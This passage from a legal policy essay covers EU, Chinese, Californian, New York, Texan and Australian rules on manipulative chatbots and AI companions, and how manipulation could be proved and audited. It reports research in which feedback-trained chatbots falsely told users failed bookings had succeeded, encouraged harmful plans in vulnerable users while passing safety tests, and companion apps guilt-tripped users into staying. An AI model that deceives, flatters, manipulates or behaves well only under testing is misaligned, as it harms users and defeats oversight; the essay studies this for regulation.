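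An authority would still have to decide what counts as manipulation, which is disputed. The proposal avoids this problem only in its blacklist, which bans certain practices in all circumstances, so an official needs to establish just that a listed practice was used. The blacklist has 62 entries, ten of them on deceptive design, according to Dolejš's *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, an article for a Czech business technology magazine. These ten include creating an impression of scarcity, presenting a refusal as the wrong choice, and making it seem that the highlighted option is the only one.

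Many of these tricks are probably illegal already. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), a policy adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, accepts this in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, but argues that the tricks have spread while regulators have had to establish unfairness through complex assessments. The Commission's own figures support her. It found manipulative marketing on more than 80% of popular shopping websites and apps, according to Kitson (2026), in *EU unveils Digital Fairness Act to curb manipulative online sales tactics*.

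Because a fixed list soon becomes outdated, the proposal would let the Commission add new deceptive designs to the blacklist, or modify the existing entries on them, by delegated act. Under this faster procedure, the Commission adopts the rule itself and Parliament or the Council can object. At present, only the legislators can change the blacklist. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) welcomes the new power, which covers only the entries on digital tricks, but would extend it to the whole blacklist. Opponents may object that the power is already too wide, since EU law reserves the essential elements of legislation for the legislators, and a new outright ban might be one of them.

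### Continued use as a decision

Consumer law's focus on "transactional decisions" is hard to apply to free services, whose users may never pay. Article 3(3) of the proposal resolves this by counting continued use of a service as a transactional decision. Sibony and colleagues say this clarifies how authorities and courts now interpret the current directive, so some companies may already be subject to this rule.

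The rule matters a great deal for chatbots. Suppose a man means to log off at eleven, and his companion app keeps him there until one by hinting that it has a secret to tell him. He has spent no money, but consumer law would still protect his decision to stay. The authority could ask whether the hint was misleading or manipulative without having to prove that losing two hours of sleep was a significant harm.

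The Commission was more cautious about features that hold people's attention without deceiving them. Article 17 of the proposal covers features that can encourage compulsive or excessive use, such as autoplay, endless scrolling, rewards for using an app every day and certain interactions with AI. According to Domínguez de Olazábal, companies would mostly only have to let users switch these features off. The Commission considered switching them off by default for everyone, but rejected this partly because it might disrupt business models and the consumer experience. In its consultation, 58% of those who supported EU action on addictive design wanted consumers to choose whether to switch the features on.

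She fears a repeat of cookie banners, whose confusing settings people clicked through until they blamed the law rather than the companies. She also wants the legislators to make clear that an off switch is no defence if the feature is manipulative. Both concerns are reasonable, and an off switch has a further weakness with chatbots. Someone can switch off a daily reward and keep the rest of the app. But if the chatbot's affection is what keeps a lonely user there, it is much less obvious what he should switch off, and he may be especially unlikely to want to.

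### AI agents and personalised advertising

Articles 26 and 27 deal with AI agents that make contracts for consumers, such as an assistant that books flights. Dolejš explains that the proposal covers any software that can decide and act with legal effect without human intervention, whether or not it meets the AI Act's definition of an AI system. The first time people use an agent, they would have to choose one of three levels of independence:

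1. The user confirms every contract.
2. The user confirms only certain kinds of contract, for example those above a chosen price.
3. The agent makes contracts without asking.

They could change this setting at any time. An agent asking for approval would first have to give basic information, including the price and the seller's identity. Christoph Busch, a law professor at Osnabrück whose work the Commission used, says this duty should stop AI agents from becoming "double agents" that secretly serve somebody else.

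These rules give people control over individual contracts but do little about how an agent shapes what they want. Having to confirm every purchase protects a woman well against an agent that would buy a €900 handbag without asking. It protects her less if a year of the agent's shopping advice has taught her to judge people by their handbags, because she will gladly confirm the purchase.

Personalised advertising is another weak point. Article 12 would ban advertisements based on profiling if the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the consumer is a minor. It would also ban targeting based on sensitive data, which in EU law includes health, religion and political opinions. The Commission's impact assessment had preferred a wider ban on personalised advertisements that exploit consumers' vulnerabilities, but a post on the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog reports finding no such ban in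 the article. The general rules on unfair practices would therefore have to cover a trader who inferred that an adult was lonely and targeted advertisements accordingly.

### Fines of up to 6%

Under the proposal, the Commission could investigate infringements that affect consumers across much of the EU and fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, or €600 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion. National authorities would handle other cases. When they pursue a case together across borders, the maximum fine would have to be at least 4% of the company's turnover in the countries concerned.

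These powers depend on two proposals. Benton (2026), in *EU plans crackdown on unfair online practices*, attributes the 6% fines to a separate enforcement reform, which would revise the rules on cooperation between consumer authorities. The Commission also needs the Digital Fairness Act, because it can only enforce rules that apply directly to companies. The present directive does not apply directly, since each member state has to write it into national law. If legislators adopted the new consumer rules but rejected the enforcement reform, national authorities would still handle most enforcement.

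### The EU's proposal on children's chatbots

Rules on deceptive design deal with individual choices, even if only the choice to keep talking, while rules on companion chatbots deal with a relationship in which no single choice may look wrong. Negreiro and Anaç (2026), writing for the European Parliament's research service in May 2026, found that very few countries had proposed laws on AI companions and that the EU had no specific framework for them. Goutbeek (2026), of the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, considered the existing EU rules insufficient and wanted the Digital Fairness Act to cover AI companions.

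The Commission chose to protect children first. On 17 September 2026 it proposed the EU KIDS Act, which covers social media, games and video platforms as well as chatbots. The main rule on chatbots, Article 14, would apply to providers whose companions or general conversational chatbots are accessible to minors. They would have to avoid features and behaviour that simulate personal relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies" (Roeingh, 2026, *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said chatbots could no longer act as "human friends" to minors, according to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*.

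Children do use chatbots in this way. In a YouGov survey of 970 French children and teenagers, reported in *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* (Galissaire, 2026), 14% of the 11- and 12-year-olds who used generative AI said they confided in it. Parents underestimated how many children that age used general-purpose AI tools at least weekly, putting the figure at 26%, while 40% of the children said they did.

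Roeingh gives an example of how dependence might develop. A companion chatbot remembers that a child was lonely the day before, says it missed her and promises always to be there. When she feels misunderstood, it encourages her to come back and talk. Each message seems kind, but over several months she may come to rely on the chatbot instead of other people. A rule on harmful content would not cover this, because none of the content is harmful.

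The proposal would also stop chatbots from using information from a minor's earlier conversations by default, unless safety requires it. This would make it harder for a chatbot to seem like someone who knows the child. The safety exception matters because a chatbot without access to a child's earlier messages about suicide could miss an emergency. Providers would have to assess the risks before launch and monitor them afterwards, although the smallest companies would be exempt from the monitoring. Social networks and games could not activate a built-in chatbot automatically or encourage minors to use it.

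Deciding when attachment becomes dependence is hard. A teenager who finds comfort in a chatbot after a bad day may be no worse off than one who keeps a diary. Roeingh sees warning signs when the chatbot acts upset because the child is leaving, presents itself as irreplaceable or draws the child away from other people. But the same design may affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently, and a provider would have to predict these differences before launch. He also notes that Article 14 does not expressly cover training, although training often makes a chatbot agreeable and affectionate.

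### Companion laws outside the EU

The table compares the KIDS Act with rules in four other places.

| Rule | What companies must not do | Whom it protects | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU KIDS Act | Simulate relationships in ways likely to create emotional dependence | Minors | Proposed in September 2026 |
| China's interim measures on human-like AI services | Induce emotional dependence, or use emotional manipulation to cause unreasonable decisions | All users, with extra rules for minors | In force since July 2026 |
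| California's SB 243 | Let users mistake a companion for a human, or run one without a suicide protocol | All users, with extra rules for known minors | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's companion law | Run a companion without a suicide protocol and regular notices that it is not human | All users | In force since November 2025 |
| Australia's digital duty of care | Fail to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm | Users of online services | Bill |

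China's rules come closest to a ban on emotional dependence that protects adults as well as minors. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published a draft in December 2025. The draft prohibited providers from designing services to replace users' social lives, control their psychology or cause addiction, and required services to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use. The final measures also prohibit virtual partners and relatives for minors. They are much stricter than American law, but phrases such as "unreasonable decisions" leave officials wide discretion.

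The two American laws mostly require disclosures and safety measures. In California, companies must tell users that a companion chatbot is AI if a reasonable person might think it was human. They must also have a procedure for responding to users' suicidal thoughts. If a company knows a user is a minor, it must remind the user to take a break at least every three hours and take steps to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

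An early version of the California bill would also have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving users rewards at unpredictable intervals, a technique familiar from slot machines. The legislature removed this requirement before passing the bill, so the final law addresses some of the worst consequences of dependence but not the features that cause it.

New York's law has no special rules for children. Its notices must appear at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours after that, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. But such notices help only people who think they are talking to a person, and someone can depend on a chatbot while knowing that it is software.

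Australia has taken a more general approach. Its government announced in November 2024 that it would legislate for a digital duty of care, requiring online services to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm to their users. A general duty can cover new features without a change in the law. But a company would not know in advance whether a chatbot that says "I missed you" breaches the duty, and a regulator or court would have to decide what harm was foreseeable.

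### What companion apps do when users say goodbye

Several of these laws could cover companion apps that manipulate users who say goodbye. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), by Julian De Freitas, Zeliha Oğuz-Uğuralp and Ahmet Kaan-Uğuralp, examined how six popular companion apps responded to 1,200 farewells. It reports that the apps used a manipulative tactic in 37% or 43% of cases, depending on the version of the paper.

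The researchers identified six tactics. Some chatbots complained that the user was leaving too soon, suggested that the chatbot would be neglected, or pressed the user to answer a question. Others hinted at something the user would miss, such as a new selfie, carried on as if the user had not said goodbye, or described physically holding the user back. One of the apps, a wellness service called Flourish, used none of these tactics, so companion apps evidently don't need them.

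The researchers then tested such messages in experiments with 3,300 American adults. Manipulative farewells increased people's engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. However, people do very little in an app after an ordinary goodbye, so a few extra messages can produce a large multiple. People kept talking out of curiosity and anger rather than enjoyment. The tactics also made them more likely to feel manipulated and to say they would stop using the app, so a company that uses these tactics may increase engagement in the short term but lose customers later.

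These farewells probably do too little harm to fall under the AI Act's ban. They may distort a decision, but a few extra minutes of chat is not a significant harm unless the messages contribute to something worse, such as serious dependence. The Digital Services Act is unlikely to cover them either, because the conversations are private. Under American unfairness law, a company could argue that users can avoid the injury by closing the app.

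The Digital Fairness Act would cover the practice much better. Leaving or staying would count as a transactional decision, and the proposed blacklist includes repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision, as Domínguez de Olazábal notes. The Digital Services Act defines an interface as any software, including apps. If the same definition applies here, a company that argues a chatbot's words are not part of its "interface" should lose. The blacklist might not cover a single plea to stay, but an authority could still use the general ban on manipulative interfaces against it.

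The KIDS Act would apply if the user were a minor, since a chatbot that claims to suffer when a child leaves is simulating a relationship in the way the Commission fears. China's rules fit this case best. The December 2025 draft required companion services to let users leave easily and to stop promptly when asked, and it prohibited providers from obstructing users who wanted to leave. But the California and New York laws would allow a chatbot to remind a user that it is AI and then beg her not to go.

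### An adult whose values change

Neither kind of ban does much when an adult's moral or political values change. Consumer law comes closest to covering such a change when it also keeps the person using a service. For example, Ingrid's advice chatbot may have learned that people return more often when it excuses their dishonesty. Under the Digital Fairness Act, an authority could argue that the chatbot manipulated her decision to keep using it. If the provider then stopped the practice, this would also help protect her moral standards, but only as a side effect.

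The argument fails if the provider has another motive. Suppose its owner believes that society is too hard on thieves, and the secret instructions don't affect how often people use the chatbot. Ingrid's views have changed just as much, but her economic behaviour may not have changed. In its explanatory memorandum, the European Commission says the new rules cover digital practices only insofar as they are commercial practices between businesses and consumers. A campaign group's free chatbot would therefore probably stay outside consumer law.

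Rules on emotional dependence protect people's values more indirectly. A child who relies on a chatbot for comfort may also accept its opinions, and may have fewer friends to contradict them. A chatbot that cannot remember earlier conversations would be less able to build on arguments from them. The KIDS Act could therefore slow a gradual change in a child's values, even though that is not its purpose. The Act would not protect adults in the EU, and people who turn 18 would lose its protection while perhaps still using the same chatbot.

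This kind of influence doesn't require dependence either. In experiments by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, biased writing assistants shifted people's opinions without any friendship or affection. A nurse who uses an AI system only to draft emails and summarise the news may never grow attached to it. No rule on AI companions would cover her use of it, even if it slowly changed what she thinks the rich owe the poor.

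China's December 2025 draft dealt with values directly. It told providers to train their systems on data consistent with "core socialist values", the official list of principles that the Chinese state promotes. Many people would not want this approach, because it gives users some protection against a company that wants to change their political values but none against a chatbot that leads them towards the government's.

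## Intent and proof when the influence is automated

A chatbot can manipulate people even if nobody at the company that made it intended it to. Laws differ on whether the company is responsible in that case. Even where intent doesn't matter, an authority has to show how the chatbot affected people, and much of the evidence is in private conversations that all differ from one another.

### Intent in Texas and in the EU

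The Texas ban requires intent. Section 552.052 of the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* (2025), in force since January 2026, prohibits developing or deploying an AI system "in a manner that intentionally aims" to incite or encourage people to harm themselves, harm someone else or commit crimes. Although the section is headed "Manipulation of human behavior", it doesn't require manipulation. A company that built a chatbot to openly urge people towards suicide would break the law even if the chatbot used no hidden technique, distorted no one's decisions and led to no injury. In that respect, the ban is easier to breach than Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act.

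Article 5(1)(a), however, covers systems that have the objective "or the effect" of distorting behaviour. The European Commission concludes that a company's intent is enough to meet this condition but isn't necessary. In Texas, a company whose chatbot learned by itself to encourage self-harm has a good defence. The outcome is less clear if the company finds out and leaves the chatbot running. Texas criminal law distinguishes between acting intentionally and acting knowingly, and a court that borrowed this distinction might find that the company knew about the harm without intending it.

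The table shows how both laws apply to a chatbot that encourages users to steal, assuming that its technique is manipulative and that the AI Act's conditions on distorted decisions and significant harm are met.

| How the behaviour arose | AI Act, as the Commission reads it | Texas |
|---|---|---|
| The company told the chatbot to encourage theft | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| The chatbot learned it in training, and the company took no precautions | Prohibited | Probably allowed |
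| The behaviour was incidental, and the company took suitable precautions | Probably allowed | Probably allowed |
| The company found out and did nothing | Prohibited | Unclear |

Texas also makes its ban hard to enforce. Only the attorney general can bring a case, and only after giving the company 60 days to fix the problem. The law presumes that the company used reasonable care unless the attorney general shows otherwise. After a complaint, the attorney general can demand "high-level" descriptions of the system's purpose, data, outputs and safeguards, but these are unlikely to show what a chatbot told one person over six months. To get transcripts, the attorney general would have to use a general power to request other documents reasonably needed for the investigation. Penalties run from $10,000 for a violation the company could have fixed to $200,000 for one it could not, with more for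 each day a violation continues.

Under one of the Texan defences, a company isn't liable if it discovers the violation through its own testing, including tests in which people deliberately try to make the system misbehave. This gives companies a reason to look for manipulation, whereas under a stricter law they might prefer not to know.

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes the legal scholar Lauren Willis's observation that most American laws on deceptive trading don't require proof of intent, but courts still treat intent as a key piece of evidence. An authority without evidence of intent, such as an incriminating email, may therefore have a weak case. In financial regulation, market manipulation must be intentional in the United States but not in the United Kingdom.

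### The word "purposefully"

The AI Act has a puzzle of its own. It prohibits "purposefully manipulative" techniques, yet it also covers effects that nobody intended.

One solution is to read one phrase as applying to the technique and the other to the distorted behaviour. The makers of a diet app might deliberately shame users who skip a weigh-in, hoping only that they will open the app more often. If some users stop eating, the technique was purposeful, but the distorted behaviour was only its effect. Under this reading, neither phrase is redundant, but the ban would not cover any manipulative technique that a system had learned without its makers' knowledge.

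The Commission reads the ban more widely. It considers a technique purposefully manipulative if people designed it to undermine someone's free choice or if it "objectively" aims to do so. The aim can belong to the AI system, because the Act's definition of an AI system includes systems with implicit objectives. So the ban can cover techniques that a system learned in training, from human feedback or from examples of manipulation in its data.

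The Commission's exception for "merely incidental" manipulation also requires suitable precautions against likely serious harm, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes. A provider therefore can't escape the ban just by showing that nobody planned the manipulation.

This combination is odd because a company's precautions don't determine whether its chatbot's behaviour was incidental. In effect, the Commission holds companies responsible for what they should have prevented, as it does with causation.

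A company could object that this almost removes the word "purposefully", which Parliament chose to add, from a ban that the Commission wants courts to interpret narrowly. The authority's best reply is that the article refers to an AI system "that deploys" the techniques, so the purpose could be the system's rather than a person's. This reply is fairly convincing when a chatbot manipulates people regularly and in a way that serves the goal of its training, but much weaker when it does so once, by chance.

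EU legislators have since written a clearer rule for AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or intimate images without consent. According to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, the new ban covers systems made for that purpose. It also covers systems that produce such material as a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" if the provider hasn't taken reasonable and adequate safety measures. Adding the same words to Article 5(1)(a) would settle most of the argument about "purposefully". "Reproducible" is especially useful because an authority can test whether a chatbot repeats a behaviour without asking what anyone intended.

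### How a chatbot learns to manipulate

Developers commonly train chatbots on human feedback. People rate the answers, and training makes the kinds of answers they rate highly more likely. This rewards the chatbot for winning approval, whether it does so by being helpful or by flattering, lying or hiding a mistake.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly retrained a small, already safety-trained language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, with other AI models playing the users. Within a few rounds, the chatbot had learned harmful ways to please them. It claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, because users couldn't see the errors. It encouraged users who were tempted by drugs or violence. When users asked about politics, it agreed with even their most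 extreme views.

At first, all the simulated users rewarded such answers. The researchers then changed the therapy conversations so that only 2% of users did. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from hints about their character, such as signs that they depended on it too much, and encouraged their harmful plans while giving almost everyone else appropriate advice. A company that checked a random sample of its conversations could easily miss this.

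The precautions they tried worked badly. Adding examples of safe behaviour, even as three-quarters of the training data, did little to reduce the harm, but it improved the chatbot's scores on standard safety tests. Using another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data was more effective. But in the booking experiment, the chatbot then stopped lying about failed bookings and instead learned to talk users out of their trips, for example by asking if they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

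This is a problem for the Commission's exception, because a company that had taken both precautions could show an authority its safety data, filter and good test scores even though its chatbot was still manipulating people.

The experiments show that such behaviour can arise, but not how often it does. The researchers designed the simulated users to reward harmful answers, and they describe one of the four settings as unrealistic. The models were also small by present standards, though the behaviour appeared in several of them.

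In a milder case involving real users, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update in April 2025, within days of releasing it, because it flattered people excessively. The company said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and believed that this and other changes had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. The flattery could have arisen without anyone at OpenAI intending it.

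More recent evidence suggests that the incentive remains. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, an AI model that predicts which answers people will prefer and supplies the scores used to train a chatbot. Developers had trained this one to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, but it sometimes gave higher scores to answers with more potential to distort users' beliefs, moral judgements or actions, and it didn't reliably discourage them. The result shows what training might reward, but the researchers did not train a new chatbot on these scores to see what it would learn.

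### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll and colleagues suggest four signs of manipulation by an AI system, but they don't combine them into a single definition because each is hard to measure and has exceptions. The simulated therapy chatbot is a useful test case because much is known about how it came to behave as it did.

A system has an incentive to influence people if influencing them increases its reward in training. The therapy chatbot clearly had one, because encouraging vulnerable users earned it better ratings. But an incentive proves little by itself, because the system may never act on it or the influence may be harmless. For example, a program that chooses maths exercises has an incentive to change what pupils believe because that is how it teaches them.

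Carroll and colleagues say that a system intends a behaviour if people can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. Intent in this sense doesn't require a conscious mind. One test is to change the circumstances and see whether the system adapts to keep its influence. The therapy chatbot gave different answers to users who differed only in their character traits, which suggests a systematic pattern rather than an accident. Carroll and colleagues stress that finding intent in a system doesn't relieve its designers of responsibility.

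Some AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an investigator might search this text for evidence of intent. Williams and colleagues found that the chatbot's reasoning almost always justified its harmful advice as being for the user's own good, so an authority might find only stated good intentions there. They also warn that such text may not reflect how the model really reached its answer.

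Influence is covert when people don't realise how the system is trying to change them. An auditor can measure this by asking them, but people can be wrong about how software works, and the question itself may lead them to say yes. The auditor could reduce this problem by also asking people who used a harmless version of the chatbot and comparing the answers.

Finally, showing harm requires comparing how the person fared with how they would have fared without the influence. Carroll and colleagues point out that this comparison often involves a political judgement, such as whether a shift in someone's opinions has made them worse off. The therapy chatbot is an easy case because few people would defend encouraging someone to take drugs.

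Franklin and colleagues used incentive, intent and covertness to explain what "purposefully manipulative" should mean in the AI Act, which treats harm as a separate condition. Their approach would give authorities something to investigate besides a company's state of mind. But it would make covertness more important than the final Act does, since the ban also covers techniques that people notice but cannot resist.

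### Why one person's case is hard to prove

If Ingrid takes €30,000 from her aunt after using an advice chatbot, an investigator can read her bank statements but cannot observe what she would have done without the chatbot. Her debts, character and friends may all have contributed. Her conversations with the chatbot may not help much either, because each one could look harmless. *Manipulation and the AI Act* argues that chatbots can do harm through such seemingly insignificant exchanges.

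Proof is harder when the harm is delayed. Franklin and colleagues warned in 2023 that a preference distorted now may lead to harmful behaviour much later. They wanted the ban to cover the manipulation of preferences directly, so that an authority would not have to wait for the behaviour. But their proposal would have created a new problem of proof, because somebody would have to measure preferences.

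Proof in an individual case is sometimes possible. A British coroner found that images and videos recommended by Instagram and Pinterest had contributed to a teenager's death. The coroner could examine what the teenager had been shown, and much of it concerned self-harm. But coroners establish how someone died, not who is liable. Ingrid's conversations would be much harder to interpret, because the chatbot mostly asked sympathetic questions about a badly paid carer.

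Personalisation also makes it harder to reconstruct what happened. According to Willis, companies that tailor messages to individuals create so many different experiences that they may be unable to monitor them all or recover them later.

### How many people a convincing test needs

If one person's case can't be proved, an authority can compare large groups. It would randomly assign people to use either the suspect chatbot or a neutral version, then count how many in each group later make a certain decision.

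Researchers usually want such a test to have 80% power and a 5% significance level. This means that it has a four-in-five chance of detecting a real effect of the expected size and, if there is no effect, only a one-in-twenty chance of wrongly reporting one. These requirements correspond to the standard values 0.84 and 1.96. If the chatbot raises the share of people who take the decision from 50% to 52%, the number needed in each group is:

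(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.52 × 0.48) ÷ (0.52 − 0.50)² ≈ 9,800

The test would therefore need about 19,600 people in total. The middle expression measures how much the results vary by chance. Because the size of the shift is squared, detecting a shift half as large would take about four times as many people.

| Share taking the decision, without and with manipulation | People needed in each group |
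|---|---|
| 50% and 60% | about 390 |
| 50% and 52% | about 9,800 |
| 50% and 51% | about 39,200 |
| 1% and 3% | about 770 |

Manipulation is harder to detect if a chatbot targets a small minority. Suppose it manipulates only the most vulnerable 2% of users, as in the experiment by Williams and colleagues, and makes them 50 percentage points more likely to take the decision. The overall share who take it then rises by only one point, from 50% to 51%. An authority that didn't know which users were targeted would need about 39,200 people in each group to detect that rise.

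A small shift can still affect many people. If half of a chatbot's ten million users would take out a loan anyway, and the chatbot persuades another 2% of users to take one out, it has caused 200,000 people to borrow. But there are 5.2 million borrowers in total, so the chance that the chatbot made the difference for any one of them is less than 4%, assuming that it didn't put anyone off borrowing. A civil court that asks what probably happened would have to reject each borrower's claim if the borrower had no other evidence, even though the company had manipulated 200,000 people.

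Influence is easier to prove when the decision is rare. If a chatbot raises the share of users who steal from 1% to 3%, it probably made the difference for two out of every three thieves. But if half of all users would have made a decision anyway, such a comparison can't show that the chatbot was more likely than not responsible for a particular user's choice. This limit matters for value change, which often shows in ordinary choices, such as working late or seeing less of a friend.

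The AI Act partly avoids this problem, because the Commission lets authorities rely on what a system is capable of doing, without proof that it affected a particular person. A good experiment could therefore help establish distortion, but it would not show that the distorted decisions were likely to cause significant harm.

### Logs and audits

The simplest remedy is to make companies keep records. For a chatbot, these would have to include the conversation, the hidden instructions and the model version, since the user's words alone don't show why the chatbot answered as it did. If the chatbot learned its behaviour in training rather than from an instruction, an authority would also need to know what the training rewarded.

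Logs also leave out most of a person's life, and single conversations, like those Sharma and colleagues studied, can't show gradual change. Linking a user's conversations over several years would reveal more, but it would also create a detailed record of that person's fears, debts and relationships, which hackers or governments might want. A law could reduce this danger by letting users keep their own records and decide whether to give them to an investigator.

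Auditors can also talk to a chatbot themselves, using scripted characters. The method Williams and colleagues used to compare vulnerable and independent users would work well for this. An auditor could write two characters with the same problem, make only one of them lonely, and see whether the chatbot treats them differently. The test costs little, and the auditor can repeat it thousands of times. It can show that a chatbot targets lonely people, but not how the conversations affect them.

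To learn that, an auditor needs a randomised experiment with real people. One possible measure is a change in users' beliefs, which *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) calls a "belief shift" and treats as a sign of manipulation. The paper reports earlier work in which AI agents with hidden incentives caused such shifts during everyday advice conversations. An auditor can record a belief shift fairly easily by asking the same question before and after a conversation. But honest advice changes beliefs too, so the auditor would have to compare the suspect chatbot with one that gives good advice and has no hidden aim.

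Such audits would be slow and expensive. The eight-week trial by Velez and colleagues, one of the most ambitious so far, had 3,160 participants. A trial of that size, split into two equal groups, could reliably detect a shift of about five percentage points in a common decision, but not a two-point shift. Auditors who tried to save money by measuring twenty outcomes in the same experiment should expect about one false alarm even from a harmless chatbot. Audits also raise an ethical problem because they expose people to influence that might harm them. Participants can consent, but if they know exactly what to look for, they may no longer react like ordinary users.

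### Tests before release

Companies could test a system for manipulation before they release it. DarkBench, which Esben Kran and colleagues published in 2025, uses 660 prompts to test a chatbot for six kinds of undesirable behaviour, including flattery, favouring the developer's own products and encouraging users to become attached to it. Across 14 models, such behaviour appeared in 48% of conversations on average. Rates differed considerably between companies, which suggests that developers can reduce it.

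The benchmark is quick because AI models judge the answers, but it only counts suspicious behaviour. It doesn't measure whether anyone changes their mind, and short exchanges can't reveal influence that builds up over months.

In 2025 Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the dangers it monitors in its most advanced models. In 2026 it published experiments on public policy, finance and health, with more than 10,000 participants in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. The experiments measured how often a model used manipulative techniques and how far it changed people's beliefs and behaviour. More frequent use of the techniques did not consistently make a model more successful. A chatbot's score on a benchmark like DarkBench therefore doesn't establish how much it influences people.

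Both kinds of test may also miss behaviour that appears only in real use. In Williams and colleagues' work, standard tests for flattery and toxic language often failed to distinguish the manipulative chatbots from the original model. When only 2% of the therapy users were vulnerable, the difference in scores disappeared. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from over 100 experts, warns that models now more often distinguish between tests and real use. A capable model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could pass every test before release.

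Testing is still worthwhile because it can catch crude manipulation at little expense and help show what a company could have foreseen. But a good result should not count as proof that the company took suitable precautions, especially if it never tested the chatbot with the kinds of people most likely to be vulnerable.

### Outside researchers and the burden of proof

Companies know the most about their own systems but have little reason to publish evidence against themselves. Carroll and colleagues say that researchers usually need a company's permission to study how its system affects users, and rarely get it because the findings might damage the company's reputation. The Digital Services Act gives approved researchers a right to data from very large online platforms and search engines. A similar right for chatbots would help, but researchers would also need to be able to run experiments,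 because data about what users did can't show what they would have done with a different chatbot.

Lawmakers could instead make companies prove that their systems don't manipulate people. The EU has taken a small step in this direction with its new rules on defective products, which cover software. National laws must apply these rules from 9 December 2026. A court may presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the injury, if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult for the injured person to prove and the person shows that it is likely. The rules cover medically recognised damage to mental health, but a change in a person's values is not that kind of injury. A broader proposal on liability for AI would have made some causal links easier to prove, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025.

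Texas does the opposite and presumes that companies took reasonable care. The attorney general must therefore prove that a company did not, using information that the company mostly holds.

There are good reasons not to reverse the burden of proof completely. To rule out a two-point shift in a common decision, a company would need an experiment at least as large as the authority's, which a small developer could not afford. Heavy fines also call for strong safeguards for the accused, and European courts already apply the presumption of innocence to large fines in competition cases. A fairer rule would require companies to explain what they can easily know: what they told the chatbot to do, what its training rewarded, and what they did when tests or complaints suggested a problem. If a company had destroyed those records, an authority could draw its own conclusions.

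### The EU code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is meant to address manipulation earlier, when a company develops the underlying model. Under the code, harmful manipulation is one of four systemic risks that providers of the most advanced models must assess. The other three are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers; cyberattacks; and loss of human control over AI.

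The code describes harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of the behaviour or beliefs of large populations, or of people who make high-stakes decisions, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. It emphasises long conversations and influence that people can't reasonably detect. Providers that sign the code commit to testing their models for these risks, deciding in advance what level of risk they will accept, and continuing to monitor the models after release.

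This approach has an important advantage over Article 5(1)(a) because a company must consider how its model could affect people's beliefs before anyone has made a harmful decision, and nobody has to prove that a particular user was manipulated. The code doesn't mention values in this passage, but a company that tests whether long conversations change beliefs could measure values in the same experiment.

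The code is voluntary, however, and Meta announced in 2025 that it would not sign. The AI Act requires all providers of these models to assess systemic risks, but those that do not sign have more freedom in how they do it. Providers that sign still choose many of their own tests and set their own limits on acceptable risk, so two careful companies could reach different conclusions about the same model.

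The focus on large populations also leaves a gap, because a chatbot that manipulates a few thousand vulnerable people might do severe harm without posing a systemic risk. The code's duties on manipulation apply to the provider of the advanced model, which may not be the company that runs the chatbot. The provider of Ingrid's advice service could build it on another company's model and add the secret instructions itself. The model's developer could test the model thoroughly and never learn what those instructions were.

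## Who enforces the bans and what they have done

If Ingrid's advice service runs on another company's model, a national authority would have to investigate any suspected breach of Article 5. If the model's developer runs the service itself, the European Commission's AI Office handles the case.

### Three kinds of authority

National market surveillance authorities, which check whether products in the EU comply with its laws, oversee most AI systems. In the Digital Omnibus of July 2026, the European Parliament and Council of the EU made the AI Office solely responsible for two groups of systems: those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model or one from the same corporate group, and those that are, or form part of, a very large online platform or search engine. National authorities still oversee some systems in the first group, such as those for critical infrastructure and the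 courts. The European Data Protection Supervisor oversees AI systems that EU institutions provide or use.

| System | Who supervises it |
|---|---|
| A developer's chatbot, built on its own model | AI Office |
| A chatbot inside a very large social network, run by the same company | AI Office |
| A companion app built on another company's model | National authority |
| An assistant that the European Parliament uses | European Data Protection Supervisor |

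Which authority supervises a company depends on whether the company built its own model, not on the type of manipulation. Two companion apps could therefore send their users identical messages and answer to different authorities. Some cases would involve both authorities. If a counselling service in Lyon runs a developer's chatbot for its clients, the AI Office supervises the developer and the French authority supervises the service.

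A national authority that suspects a company under the AI Office's supervision can ask the Office to look into it. The Office must reply within four months and give reasons if it decides not to act.

The AI Office can demand information, inspect business premises in the EU, and order a company to explain its system, give access to it, and keep data and documents. These powers would help in a case like Ingrid's, because investigators could ask for the chatbot's hidden instructions and stop the company from deleting conversations, though they could not recover anything it had already deleted.

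National authorities can require a company to correct, withdraw or recall a system, generally within 15 working days, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026). For an online chatbot, withdrawal would mean switching it off for the users concerned.

### What a complainant can do

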